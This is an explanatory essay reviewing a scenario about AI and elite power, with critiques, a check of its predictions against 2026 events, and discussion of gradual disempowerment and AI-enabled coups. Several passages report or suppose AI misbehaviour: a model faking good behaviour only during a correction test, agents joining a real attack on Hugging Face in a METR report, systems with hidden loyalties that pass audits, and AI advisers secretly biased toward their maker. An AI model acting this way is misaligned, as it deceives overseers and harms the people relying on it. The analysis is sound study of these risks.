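In the story, Anthropic knows by 2027 how to train a model so that people can later correct its goals. Without a success like this, the owners might lose control along with everyone else. One reader pointed out that researchers could easily fool themselves about whether the training worked. If they test a model by telling it that it is free and watching whether it returns to its old behaviour, a clever model may recognise the test and behave well only during it.

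Laine also assumes that AI cannot improve itself very quickly. In the scenario, Anthropic's systems in 2028 are better than people at programming and at many parts of AI research, but they still need large, expensive experiments to find out what works, and they lack good judgement about which experiments to run. These limits keep any company from suddenly pulling far ahead of the others.

Robots take years to develop and build because they must learn from data collected in real homes and factories, and new factories need land, energy and raw materials. Robot production grows about fourfold a year in the early 2030s. This is extremely fast by historical standards, but it leaves time for an election, a new law and a race for licences before robots can do most manual jobs.

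Finally, power stays divided. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI compete in the United States, Chinese companies are only a year or two behind, and AI makes software easier to defend than to attack. No company can outgrow all its rivals, and neither country can safely stop building AI.

### Would it all happen much faster?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, praised the story but expected AI to advance faster than it describes. He accepted that AI research would depend on slow experiments, but still calculated that superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically everything) would arrive less than a year after the point the story reaches in 2027 and 2028.

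Another reader complained that progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. The reader expected a robot economy to multiply as fast as grass within a year or two, but thought the story had it doubling about once a year for decades. Laine replied that progress doesn't slow down around 2030. The AI systems in his story keep getting more intelligent, but they sometimes have to wait for experiments, and by then so little depends on raw intelligence that people hardly notice the improvement.

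Laine's own figures imply even faster growth than that. Robot labour rises from the equivalent of about a billion workers in 2035 to 4.5 trillion in 2040, doubling about every five months. He and his critics therefore both expect explosive growth, and mainly disagree about whether it starts around 2030 or in the second half of the 2030s. Laine's scenario has a weakness here too. A reader asked why the AI systems of 2031 would still be no better than people at long projects. People learn to plan over years within a single lifetime, and companies would have a huge incentive to find a way to teach machines to do the same.

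Gradual entrenchment depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrived in 2029, there would be no time for the PROSPER Act, Europe's patronage system or the slow decline in the elite's sense of duty. Whoever controlled the leading systems that year could have a decisive advantage while most people still had jobs and the right to vote, and armies still relied on human soldiers. That would be closer to a sudden seizure of power, or at least an opportunity for one.

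### Would companies replace the government?

One reader expected that by 2040 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would have effectively replaced the American government, because their robots would give them a monopoly on violence. Laine answered that politicians are good at recognising threats to their own power, and that there is only one federal government, while several AI companies compete with each other. He also noted that his story does not cover companies in the mid and late 2030s.

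The reader was not persuaded, because politicians might react only when a company could obviously automate everyone's job, and by then it might also be able to build a robot army that no government could defeat. Persuasive AI could meanwhile convince the public that the company had the better claim to rule.

Laine's answer is stronger for the early years. Companies that need permits, power lines and military contracts are easy for a government to threaten, and in the PROSPER Act legislators dictate how robot manufacturers may do business. The answer is weaker for 2036, when the president uses machines to remove foreign governments, because somebody has to build and update those machines. If the army's suppliers could refuse to update them, legal authority would matter less. The story leaves companies out of its last years, so it doesn't address whether politicians or owners would ultimately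 be in charge.

A third reader asked why there was no nuclear war, since North Korea or Iran might see an attack as their last chance before the superpowers became unbeatable. In the story, American defences against long-range missiles work by 2034, but rivals would have had several years' warning.

### The story's record so far

The story's claims about its first two years can be tested against events up to early October 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, provides useful evidence on jobs. A September 2026 MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's research on software. Reuters covered Anthropic's revenue in August in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, and the Associated Press covered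 a White House agreement in September in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described a serious loss of control in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*.

| Claim in the story | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| In 2026, hiring of new software engineers basically stops, but few people lose their jobs | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers | Right about who suffers first, probably too strong on hiring |
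| By 2026, people and AI write more code in a week than the world wrote in 2020 | Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by 30% | Probably far too high |
| In 2025 and 2026, the rest of the industry pays Anthropic surprisingly little attention | Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters | Wrong |
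| In 2026, AI starts to matter in American politics but is not a top issue | In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI controls, as the Associated Press reported | Leaders took it up sooner than in the story |
| Up to 2027, researchers catch models scheming only in artificial or ambiguous situations | METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents joined a real attack on the company Hugging Face during a July 2026 test | Too reassuring |

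The story's predictions about work have held up best. Young people have borne the early effects while established staff have mostly kept their jobs, as Laine's account of cautious managers would predict. The story was less accurate about politics. Its American officials still can't see in late 2027 why Anthropic thinks its newest model is important, whereas the real White House was negotiating with AI companies a year earlier. Earlier attention could help governments keep control of the companies, but it could also bring governments and companies closer together.

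The Hugging Face attack matters most for the rest of the scenario, because everything after 2027 assumes that owners can control their systems. The attack makes alignment look harder to achieve in 2027, when Laine predicts it will succeed, but one incident does not show that it will fail. His prediction that investors will sour on software and AI near the end of 2026 is also not yet due.

### How consultants and think tanks imagine it

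Organisations that advise companies and governments have written more cautious scenarios. In April 2026, the consulting firm BCG published four scenarios for 2050, of which "Digital Darwinism" is the closest to Laine's. In it, governments retreat, companies dominate, and people spend most of their time in virtual reality with AI companions. The richest 1% hold nearly half of the world's wealth, up from about a third today, which would be the highest share since the early 1900s.

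World output grows 4% a year in "Digital Darwinism" and nearly triples by 2050, while factories in Laine's scenario produce a thousand times as much by 2040. *Beyond Tomorrow* (Lang, Iny and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the BCG scenarios, explains that they are not forecasts and deliberately exclude unlikely shocks such as a technological singularity. That choice keeps their range close to the historical record, so their lower growth is not evidence that Laine is exaggerating.

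"Digital Darwinism" also describes inequality more than entrenchment. The richest 1% of the world in 2050 would number nearly 100 million people, far too many to act as one ruling group. A century ago, voters introduced heavy taxes on the rich even though the richest 1% held a similar share of wealth. A second BCG scenario, "AI Abundance", shows how much depends on politics. Growth is even faster, at 5% a year, but rich countries tax automation to pay their citizens an income, and the richest 1% of Americans' share of wealth falls from 35% to 30%.

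The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* extend only a few years ahead. "Big AI" is the most relevant to ownership. In it, five American companies come to dominate the market because they control chips, cloud computing and the software that people already use, and the US government restricts powerful models that anyone could download.

"Big AI" has two endings. In "The agent economy", a European company trains a competitive model on a European computing cluster. One American company carries out its threat to leave the European Union, but the other four stay because customers have an alternative. In "Silicon blackmail", there is no European alternative. Two companies suspend their European operations in 2027, and the remaining three hint that they will follow unless Brussels weakens its rules. The European Commission refuses, the companies start to pause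 their services, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital systems running.

This is close to the fifteen-year sketch at the beginning, in which owners threaten to suspend the tax office and hospitals, but it happens by 2028, when AI agents still need human supervision and most people still have jobs. A company could therefore gain power over a government well before AI can replace human labour, if the government had no other supplier. There is little about this route in Laine's story, where the state usually gets its way with companies.

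### Why the detail is no evidence

A detailed story can show whether a broad theory is consistent. To turn the claim that states will lose interest in their people into a sequence of events, Laine had to decide who loses work first, what they demand, and which army still needs soldiers when they demand it. These choices show how much depends on office jobs disappearing before manual ones, because the delay gives politicians several years of practice at buying off angry workers. If robots and office software had arrived together, the same voters might have won more, or there might have been no time to pass any law.

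Writing everything down also exposes gaps, such as the missing companies of the late 2030s and the lack of an explanation for why voters don't vote for bigger grants. Dates let readers see which predictions were wrong, which is hard to do with a general warning about inequality.

None of this makes the story likely. Suppose it needs ten developments, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is about 11%, and the chance of twenty is about 1%. Each added detail makes a story less probable but easier to picture, and so easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this effect even among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade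 Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave a higher estimate on average, even though its event could not happen without the first group's.

Gradual entrenchment could still be much more likely than Laine's version of it, since it doesn't need the PROSPER Act, a war over Mars or a Chinese promise about a billion people. A fair estimate would require adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could happen and identifying what they have in common. In Laine's version, the essential steps are that machines replace both workers and soldiers while their owners remain in control, and that voters fail to secure a lasting claim on the proceeds before then. Laine explains in fair detail how the first could happen but writes much less about the second.

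## Losing influence without a coup: who would end up in control

At the end of Laine's story, the owners still legally own the robot economy but no longer direct it. Kulveit and colleagues think something similar could happen wherever machines replace people in most of what a society does. They call this *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI or person plotting it. If they are right, an elite might entrench itself and then lose control too. Others expect a few people to stay in charge, possibly while elections continue as usual.

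### How replacing people would weaken their influence

People steer society deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state have served people mainly because none of them could run without people.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and most consumers get their money by working. A café opens because its customers have wages to spend, and they have wages because other businesses need their labor. If AI did the work, households would lose most of their income unless someone redistributed money to them. AI systems would also increasingly choose companies' suppliers, investments and staff.

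This could leave people worse off only relative to the rest of the economy. They might live better than today while a growing share of output went to things no person had asked for, such as computing infrastructure for other AI systems. In a more extreme case, AI operations would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing might then become unaffordable even as the economy grew very fast, although digital entertainment could stay almost free.

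Regulation, like the tax code, favours machines over workers, because employers must follow minimum-wage and safety rules for employees but face few equivalent costs for AI. Expectations could also speed up the replacement of workers, because people who think AI will soon take over a job have less reason to train for it, which leaves fewer skilled people to compete with the AI when it arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. They treat ideas, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Plenty of harmful ideas have spread this way, but only living people could pass them on. A belief that led all its followers to starve would die out with them. This limit would disappear if AI systems could create ideas, pass them on and act on them.

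Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar character in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm. It spread largely because people found it fascinating, but also because models could easily reproduce it.

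Human culture could flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach more people than before, while the cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

States would change in the ways described earlier as they came to need fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The law might also become harder to understand. Politicians could rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law says. Citizens might then need AI to find out what their rights were.

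### Whether one loss would speed up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence travels between the economy, government and public opinion by the same routes that might let a healthy one correct the others. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and attitudes to smoking. An AI company could similarly spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and a friendlier public, and earn more as a result.

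Attempts to protect people could also move the problem elsewhere. A state gains leverage over citizens by sharing out AI wealth, and if it policed AI-made media to protect them from manipulation, it would also gain power over what they read. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would avoid this, but it would let harmful cultural trends influence the government faster.

How bad this gets depends on which way the influence runs, as an invented example shows. Let $x$ be people's influence over each of the three systems, as a fraction of what they have today. Suppose AI would erode it by 2% a year even if the systems didn't affect each other, and that losses in the other systems erode it by up to another 5%:

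$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.02x - 0.05x(1-x)$$

The second term reduces the influence people would keep after fifty years from about 37% to about 10%. If the second minus sign were a plus, the influence people kept in one system would help them win back what they had lost in another. They would then have about 66% left after fifty years, and would never fall below 60%.

Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, but scientists, courts and campaigners eventually overcame their influence, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why AI could weaken this kind of correction, since critics might have less money and governments less need to listen. They don't estimate how strong the harmful and helpful effects would be, so their paper shows that the downward spiral is plausible, but not that it is likely.

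### Would the owners lose control too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could gradually lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. He argues that the convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among some humans. He guesses that a scenario in which researchers solve alignment but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

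His economic argument is that money would end up with fewer people but would not pass to AI systems, because people would still own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the people who own capital. If they did earn wages, competition among copies would push their pay down to roughly the cost of the computing power they ran on, so they could save very little. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

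One reader replied that the same argument would prove monkeys had nothing to fear from humans as long as humans were poor. Davidson answered that human industry has never tried to serve monkeys, whereas AI systems would work for their owners. His answer holds only if the systems are aligned with their owners.

Davidson also expects owners to shape culture, because they would be its main customers. Kulveit disagreed in the comments, arguing that culture largely determines what customers want. He gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous social media accounts for small payments. He thinks these people influence right-wing debate in America and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is over ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems producing culture, and that bad ideas had not stopped Musk from being exceptionally productive.

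The argument about governments is the most important for elite entrenchment. Davidson says a few dozen people lead the most important states and AI companies, which is few enough to make a deal. If their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would learn that they were about to lose everything. He cannot see why they would keep competing until none of them had any power.

Kulveit doubts that those few dozen people are in control even now, because the head of a large organisation often serves it more than directs it. A government's AI systems would probably be loyal to the government as an institution, so its leaders might end up only approving what the systems proposed. If the systems were loyal to a president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. He compares future leaders to the British king. His Majesty's Revenue and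 Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has any real say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power so smoothly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and his son James II lost his throne in a revolution. That is true, but the monarchy lost much of its remaining power with little violence. No British monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708 or dismissed a government since 1834. The bigger problem with the comparison is that Parliament consisted of people who wanted the king's power. If AI systems wanted nothing for themselves, other people would be the most likely to take power from the owners, and some human group would still be in charge.

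One of Kulveit's co-authors said owners could also lose by accepting a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let AI take over. Anyone who refused would fall behind those who accepted. Davidson replied that if AI were aligned, owners could hand over control to systems that represented their interests. The co-author was more worried that safe systems might perform much worse than unsafe ones, in which case competition could stop people from using an existing solution to alignment.

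Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. In his version, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree before anything could change. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they spend over 99% of the resources they control on aims that people don't value. People adopt beliefs that justify this and prefer advisers that flatter them. Countries can't make a deal because none will let another's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify that the country would keep its promises. He found this story more coherent than he had expected but still thought it unlikely.

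For owners to stay in charge of what they own, several things would have to be true:

- Their AI systems would have to serve their interests for decades, and warn them when a profitable choice would cost them control.
- They would have to listen to those warnings, which powerful people often don't do with human advisers.
- Keeping control would have to be cheap enough that careful owners didn't lose to careless ones. Otherwise, the owners would have to agree on limits and be able to check that everyone kept to them.
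- Whoever enforced property rights would have to go on recognising the owners' claims.

The third condition seems the least certain, because no owner can meet it alone. Nine people could coordinate more easily than nine thousand, so the more concentrated AI wealth became, the better its owners' chances of keeping control. A small group that could coordinate well enough to avoid gradual disempowerment would also be well placed to entrench itself.

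### Control without cancelling elections

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* focuses on outcomes in which a few people hold power. Hadshar works with Davidson at Forethought and wrote the article for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major world problems. She describes three things that could concentrate power: deliberate power grabs, enormous wealth, and what she calls epistemic interference, in which most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together. She expects them to be most dangerous in combination.

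In her invented scenario, an American company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. AI then improves very quickly, and Chinese rivals are only months behind. The American government responds by putting all the country's AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

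By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with a rival, Paradox AI, because the new company would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would wreck the economy and let China overtake the United States, and the president's proposal fails. The models run on Apex technology and subtly favour the company, but less advanced AI systems can't detect the bias. When citizens ask about the merger, their own AI advisers, most of them built by Apex or Paradox, argue that it serves the national interest.

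By 2035, the American economy has tripled, which would be growth of about 20% a year if measured from 2029. Executives' AI systems now draft most of the council's proposals, assess the options and decide what information its other members see. The executives could openly take over the council but don't need to.

This story falls between gradual entrenchment and sudden seizure. It takes six years, and the council, the contracts and the merger could all be legal. But Apex wins partly through deception, because its systems secretly favour it. In a purely gradual version, the bias would have to arise unintentionally. Hadshar thinks this could happen if nobody looked carefully at how a company's training methods affected its systems' advice.

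She described a less dramatic version in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In it, American political parties use AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the AI favours candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so elections are about who will pay voters the most. Voters get richer and are fairly content, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

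That fills a gap in Laine's story, since Laine never explains why an electorate living on public money wouldn't vote for more of it. In Hadshar's version, voters do. Higher grants might cost the owners very little compared with their wealth, and voters who care mainly about grants may never ask for control over AI. But parties would still need to keep out any candidate who offered both higher grants and control over AI. Popular outsiders have sometimes won nominations against the wishes of party leaders, as Donald Trump did in 2016, so biased candidate selection might fail unless the companies also influenced voters directly.

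Qureshi asked why almost everyone would fail to prevent something that almost nobody wanted. Even the rich and powerful could lose if a smaller group overtook them. Hadshar replied that courts, laws and social norms developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed. If a company's AI systems worked fifty times as fast as people, a two-year lawsuit would give each of its AI lawyers and lobbyists the equivalent of a century to prepare.

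Voters and rival elites might also be distracted by the threat of war, unemployment or the question of whether AI systems deserve rights. Some might not recognise the danger, because the decisive deals would look like ordinary lobbying. Others might recognise it but accept a payoff. If returns on capital were high enough, anyone with savings, including many of the people best able to resist, could become very rich by today's standards.

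Hadshar considers such an outcome likely enough to be very concerning but far from guaranteed, and she gives no numerical estimates. She thinks it "decently likely" that AI will replace human workers and that some developers will gain a large lead. She is less sure which route to power matters most, and gives deliberate power grabs less weight than Davidson does. She also thinks AI might improve public understanding by making facts easier to check. Although AI could help rulers keep power for much longer than past dictators, she distrusts predictions that anything will last forever.

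Her uncertainty is reasonable, because most of the evidence for her account is plausible mechanisms. Some versions of it require AI to improve explosively fast. Economic dependence and confusion could matter more if AI improved slowly, but she expects institutions would cope if the world kept changing at its present pace.

### How money becomes influence

Campaign donations and lobbying are the most familiar ways for rich people to influence governments. The best-known evidence on whose wishes American policy follows comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's 2014 paper *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they supported a particular policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared the effects of the views of middle-income people, the views of people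 richer than 90% of the population, and the positions of major interest groups.

When Gilens and Page looked at middle-income support alone, it seemed to make a policy more likely to be adopted. But when they considered it together with the views of affluent people and interest groups, only the affluent and the interest groups had a clear effect, and middle-income views had almost none. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported.

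Critics pointed out that the affluent and middle-income groups usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle group 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's statistical model explained little of what governments did and could greatly underestimate ordinary people's influence.

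These criticisms make it hard to maintain that ordinary Americans had no influence. But Gilens and Page's reply still matters for AI. They argued that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too are lucky and have no power of their own. At present, an engineer and a shop assistant both want a strong job market and functioning schools. If AI replaced both workers while a few owners lived on capital, the owners and everyone else would have fewer interests in common. They would disagree about policy more often, and the study's findings on who wins such disagreements would matter more.

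The study is weak evidence about billionaires, because its threshold for affluence was equivalent to a household income of about $146,000 in 2012. Research on donations and lobbying is more relevant. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them that the attendees were donors. Those offices were over three times as likely to make senior policymakers available. But access does not guarantee a vote. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found that policy usually did not change and that the side with more resources did not reliably win.

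A political system that favours inaction can make it harder for rich people to pass new laws they want, but it offers less protection against entrenchment. Owners who already held most AI capital would mainly need to prevent a tax or a breakup, so inaction would suit them.

AI could also end the shortage of good lobbyists, which limits lobbying in practice. Hadshar imagines a separate campaign for every member of Congress, with personalised arguments, money and expert AI help with re-election. Opponents could use AI too, but the owners could afford more of it and might keep the best systems for themselves.

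### Governments that can't change supplier

A company can gain more direct influence when a government depends on it. In September 2022, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine had its own army and government but no comparable satellite network.

Governments and companies can depend on each other. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, the spacecraft that NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. SpaceX needed the government's business, and the government could have made it very hard for the company to operate.

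Labour-replacing AI could weaken the government's position in this bargain. A company that earned most of its money elsewhere would care less about losing a public contract. A ministry that had dismissed its staff would find it harder to manage without the company, especially once people no longer knew how to do the work. If several suppliers were equally good, the government could switch, provided it had kept its data and systems in a form that a competitor could take over.

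### What people and officials believe

Wealthy owners have long used newspapers and television to influence politics. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared American towns whose cable companies had introduced the conservative channel Fox News with similar towns that didn't yet have it. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000, a small effect but enough to decide a very close election.

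AI may persuade people more effectively than humans can, because it can answer each person's objections. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone to make one donation is much easier than getting a whole country to accept permanent rule by a few people, especially when opponents can use AI to argue back.

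Qureshi mentioned research suggesting that most people still get their news from established outlets and are harder to mislead than many assume. She also doubted that anyone would trust a chatbot's opinion of the company that made it. Hadshar expects people to rely on AI anyway, because events will move too fast to follow without it. A biased AI adviser could then do more harm by omitting facts than by making bad arguments, since users can't object to omissions they don't notice.

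Hadshar thinks the sources that journalists and judges use may matter more than what the general public sees. Officials already struggle to check the output of complicated systems. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, mostly of theft or false accounting, in cases that used evidence from faulty accounting software called Horizon. Courts normally presumed that computers worked properly, and ministers repeated the Post Office's assurances. The High Court confirmed in 2019 that the software had serious bugs, but years later the Post Office was still paying its supplier, Fujitsu, to run it.

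The truth about Horizon came out because the victims sued, journalists investigated and a former Fujitsu engineer described what he had seen. The system was very large, but independent experts could still examine the evidence of its faults. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a harder case, in which one company's AI is so far ahead that only that company's systems can check it. If the company had also replaced its engineers with AI, there might be no former employee to speak out.

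Officials' ignorance is a different problem from corruption. An honest minister who refused every donation could still do what a supplier wanted if all the available advice favoured it. Using advisers from competing companies would help, provided those companies had different interests. Apex and Paradox, for example, would both want their merger to go ahead.

### Could the state simply take the companies over?

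Sceptics can reply that companies don't have armies. Governments can tax them, break them up or nationalise them, and have done all of these to very powerful firms. Enormous wealth and an important business don't always protect an owner from the state. In 2003, Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and a state company later took over the main assets of his oil firm. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped a record share sale by Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

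These cases are strong evidence that wealth does not automatically become political control. An AI company's data centres are on some country's territory, and its property rights depend on that country's courts and police. Even the richest owner is vulnerable as long as the army is staffed by people loyal to the government.

But neither case made the government answer to its citizens. The Russian and Chinese leaderships became harder to challenge after they disciplined their billionaires. Nationalising AI would similarly give whoever ran the state control of AI, the income from it, and the machines that had removed the state's need for workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about redistribution, and it applies even more strongly to ownership. Officials could therefore become the small unaccountable group.

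Democratic governments also face legal limits when they use force against companies. President Truman seized America's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back. Courts that stop a president from ruling by decree can also protect owners whose wealth threatens democracy. A government that ignored the courts might defeat the owners but would remove one of the main restraints on its own power.

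A democracy could still nationalise AI lawfully and keep control of it through parliament, independent courts and competitive elections, as Norway has done with its oil. It would have to act while those institutions still worked and officials could still judge the companies' claims for themselves. Officials and executives might also stop being separate groups, as they do on the council in Hadshar's scenario, and then have little reason to restrain each other. The president in that scenario is still commander-in-chief when the objection to the merger fails, but the economic forecasts used to counter the objection come from models that run on Apex technology.

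## Warning signs of gradual entrenchment and of sudden seizure

Everyone would notice a sudden seizure of power once it happened, while gradual entrenchment might be complete before most people agreed that it had begun. Both could have warning signs, but those of a coup are easier to describe because coups have a long history and a clear end point.

### What might come before an AI-enabled coup

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, attributes this rarity to the number of people a coup needs. Its leader has to win over soldiers, and in an established democracy most soldiers are loyal to its institutions and expect others to be too. AI that could control robots and outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons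 design and hacking might make those people unnecessary. The report identifies three developments that would make such a coup more likely.

One warning sign is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup. In one of the report's examples, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival country is threatening war. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

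AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the executives of leading AI companies are the most likely to arrange this. Companies increasingly use AI to build AI, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation of systems to the next and eventually reach governments that buy them. In April 2025, Forethought judged that this would be very difficult to do unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. It would become easier if AI replaced those people.

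The third danger is that only a few people can use the strongest systems. If everyone had equally good AI, rivals could keep one another in check. But by April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers further, or a government could merge them into one national project. Executives might keep using systems that they considered too dangerous for the public or for most of their staff. Outside auditors with weaker AI might then be unable to find a hidden loyalty in them.

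Observers could detect some of this in advance. Laws and contracts might show whom the government's AI systems must obey when an order conflicts with the law. Procurement records might show that the army bought most of its AI from one company. In another of the report's examples, a president demands systems that put his instructions first, and officials publicly resign over it. Employees of an AI company might notice that executives were exempt from the monitoring everyone else was under, or that very few people still worked on the newest model.

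None of these signs would prove that anyone was plotting a coup. Commanders-in-chief have a legitimate claim to obedience, and a government might merge AI projects to protect them from foreign spies. Because coups in mature democracies are rare, most such warnings would probably be false alarms. Tests could also miss a real threat, since an AI system with a hidden loyalty might pass all of them.

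There might also be little time to respond if AI sped up AI research. If a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it, its executives have systems six months ahead of the public's. If progress became ten times as fast, the same delay would put them ahead by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace. Forethought also thinks one project's AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Today, nobody could build a private army quickly or secretly, but a company with automated laboratories and factories might.

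Replacing most of an army's soldiers would probably still take years, and outsiders could watch it happen. But some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene, so the danger would begin well before the whole army was automated. A country might therefore have several years of visible preparation, followed by a plot lasting weeks and a takeover lasting hours. Journalists and legislators would be much more likely to notice the preparation than the plot.

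### Where governments get their money

For gradual entrenchment, Drago and Laine suggest watching where public revenue comes from. They argue that the intelligence curse would be taking hold if the average OECD country's revenue came to look more like an oil state's.

The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) puts the average corporate share of tax revenue at 12.0% for 2022, close to the figure Drago cites, and 11.9% for 2023, the latest year with final figures for every member. The share was between 8% and 9% from 1965 to 2003, then rose and fell with the financial crisis, and was 9.0% in 2010. Taxes on work still raise far more. In 2023, social security contributions supplied 25.5% of revenue and personal income tax, which people pay mostly on wages, another 23.7%.

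Corporate tax's share of tax revenue has risen slowly. At its average pace since 2010, it would not reach Norway's 2023 level of 28.8% until about 2099. Poorer countries tend to rely more on corporate tax. In a group of 135 jurisdictions, corporate tax supplied 17.3% of tax revenue in 2023, up from 12.3% in 2000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). AI can explain very little of that increase, because AI companies earned hardly any profit before 2023.

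A high corporate share can have many other causes, including oil, tax rates and the number of businesses that register as companies. Ireland's was 21.5% in 2023, largely because foreign multinationals report profits there. Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century* lists twelve places where the share was over 40%, including Equatorial Guinea and Chad but also Hong Kong and Norway. Norway's figure is much higher in that list than in the OECD data for 2023, probably because the list uses an earlier year, when gas prices were exceptionally high. The share can evidently move by more than ten percentage points without any change in how well a government treats its people.

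More recent US tax figures have moved in the opposite direction from the one Drago and Laine predict. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) reports that corporate tax receipts from October 2025 to April 2026 were 23% lower than a year earlier, while income and payroll taxes each rose by 5%. Corporate tax fell from 8.2% of federal receipts to 5.9%. By the end of June, companies had paid $86 billion less than a year earlier, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

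A boom in AI capital can lower corporate tax receipts for a while, because a 2025 tax law lets American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A company that earned $10 billion and spent $8 billion on chips would owe 21% of the remaining $2 billion, or $420 million. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would owe about $1.8 billion in the first year. Low receipts can therefore accompany a growing AI economy, and this sign could look most reassuring when owners are building fastest.

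The mix of revenue within personal taxes may be more informative. In the American figures, taxes withheld mainly from pay rose by 3%, while other income and payroll taxes, net of refunds, rose by 11%. The OECD (2025) found a similar shift between 2011 and 2023. In most of the 29 countries it studied, the share of income tax from wages fell, while the share from investment and self-employment rose. Governments still seem to need workers, however, since wages remained the largest source of income tax in all 29 countries, and higher taxes on work helped push total tax revenue to a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024.

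Tax data would also fail to show some forms of dependence. If a state owned its AI companies, it would receive much of its AI income as dividends, which do not count as tax. If it did not tax AI at all, its revenue would shrink as wages disappeared but would not come to resemble an oil state's.

### Wages and first jobs

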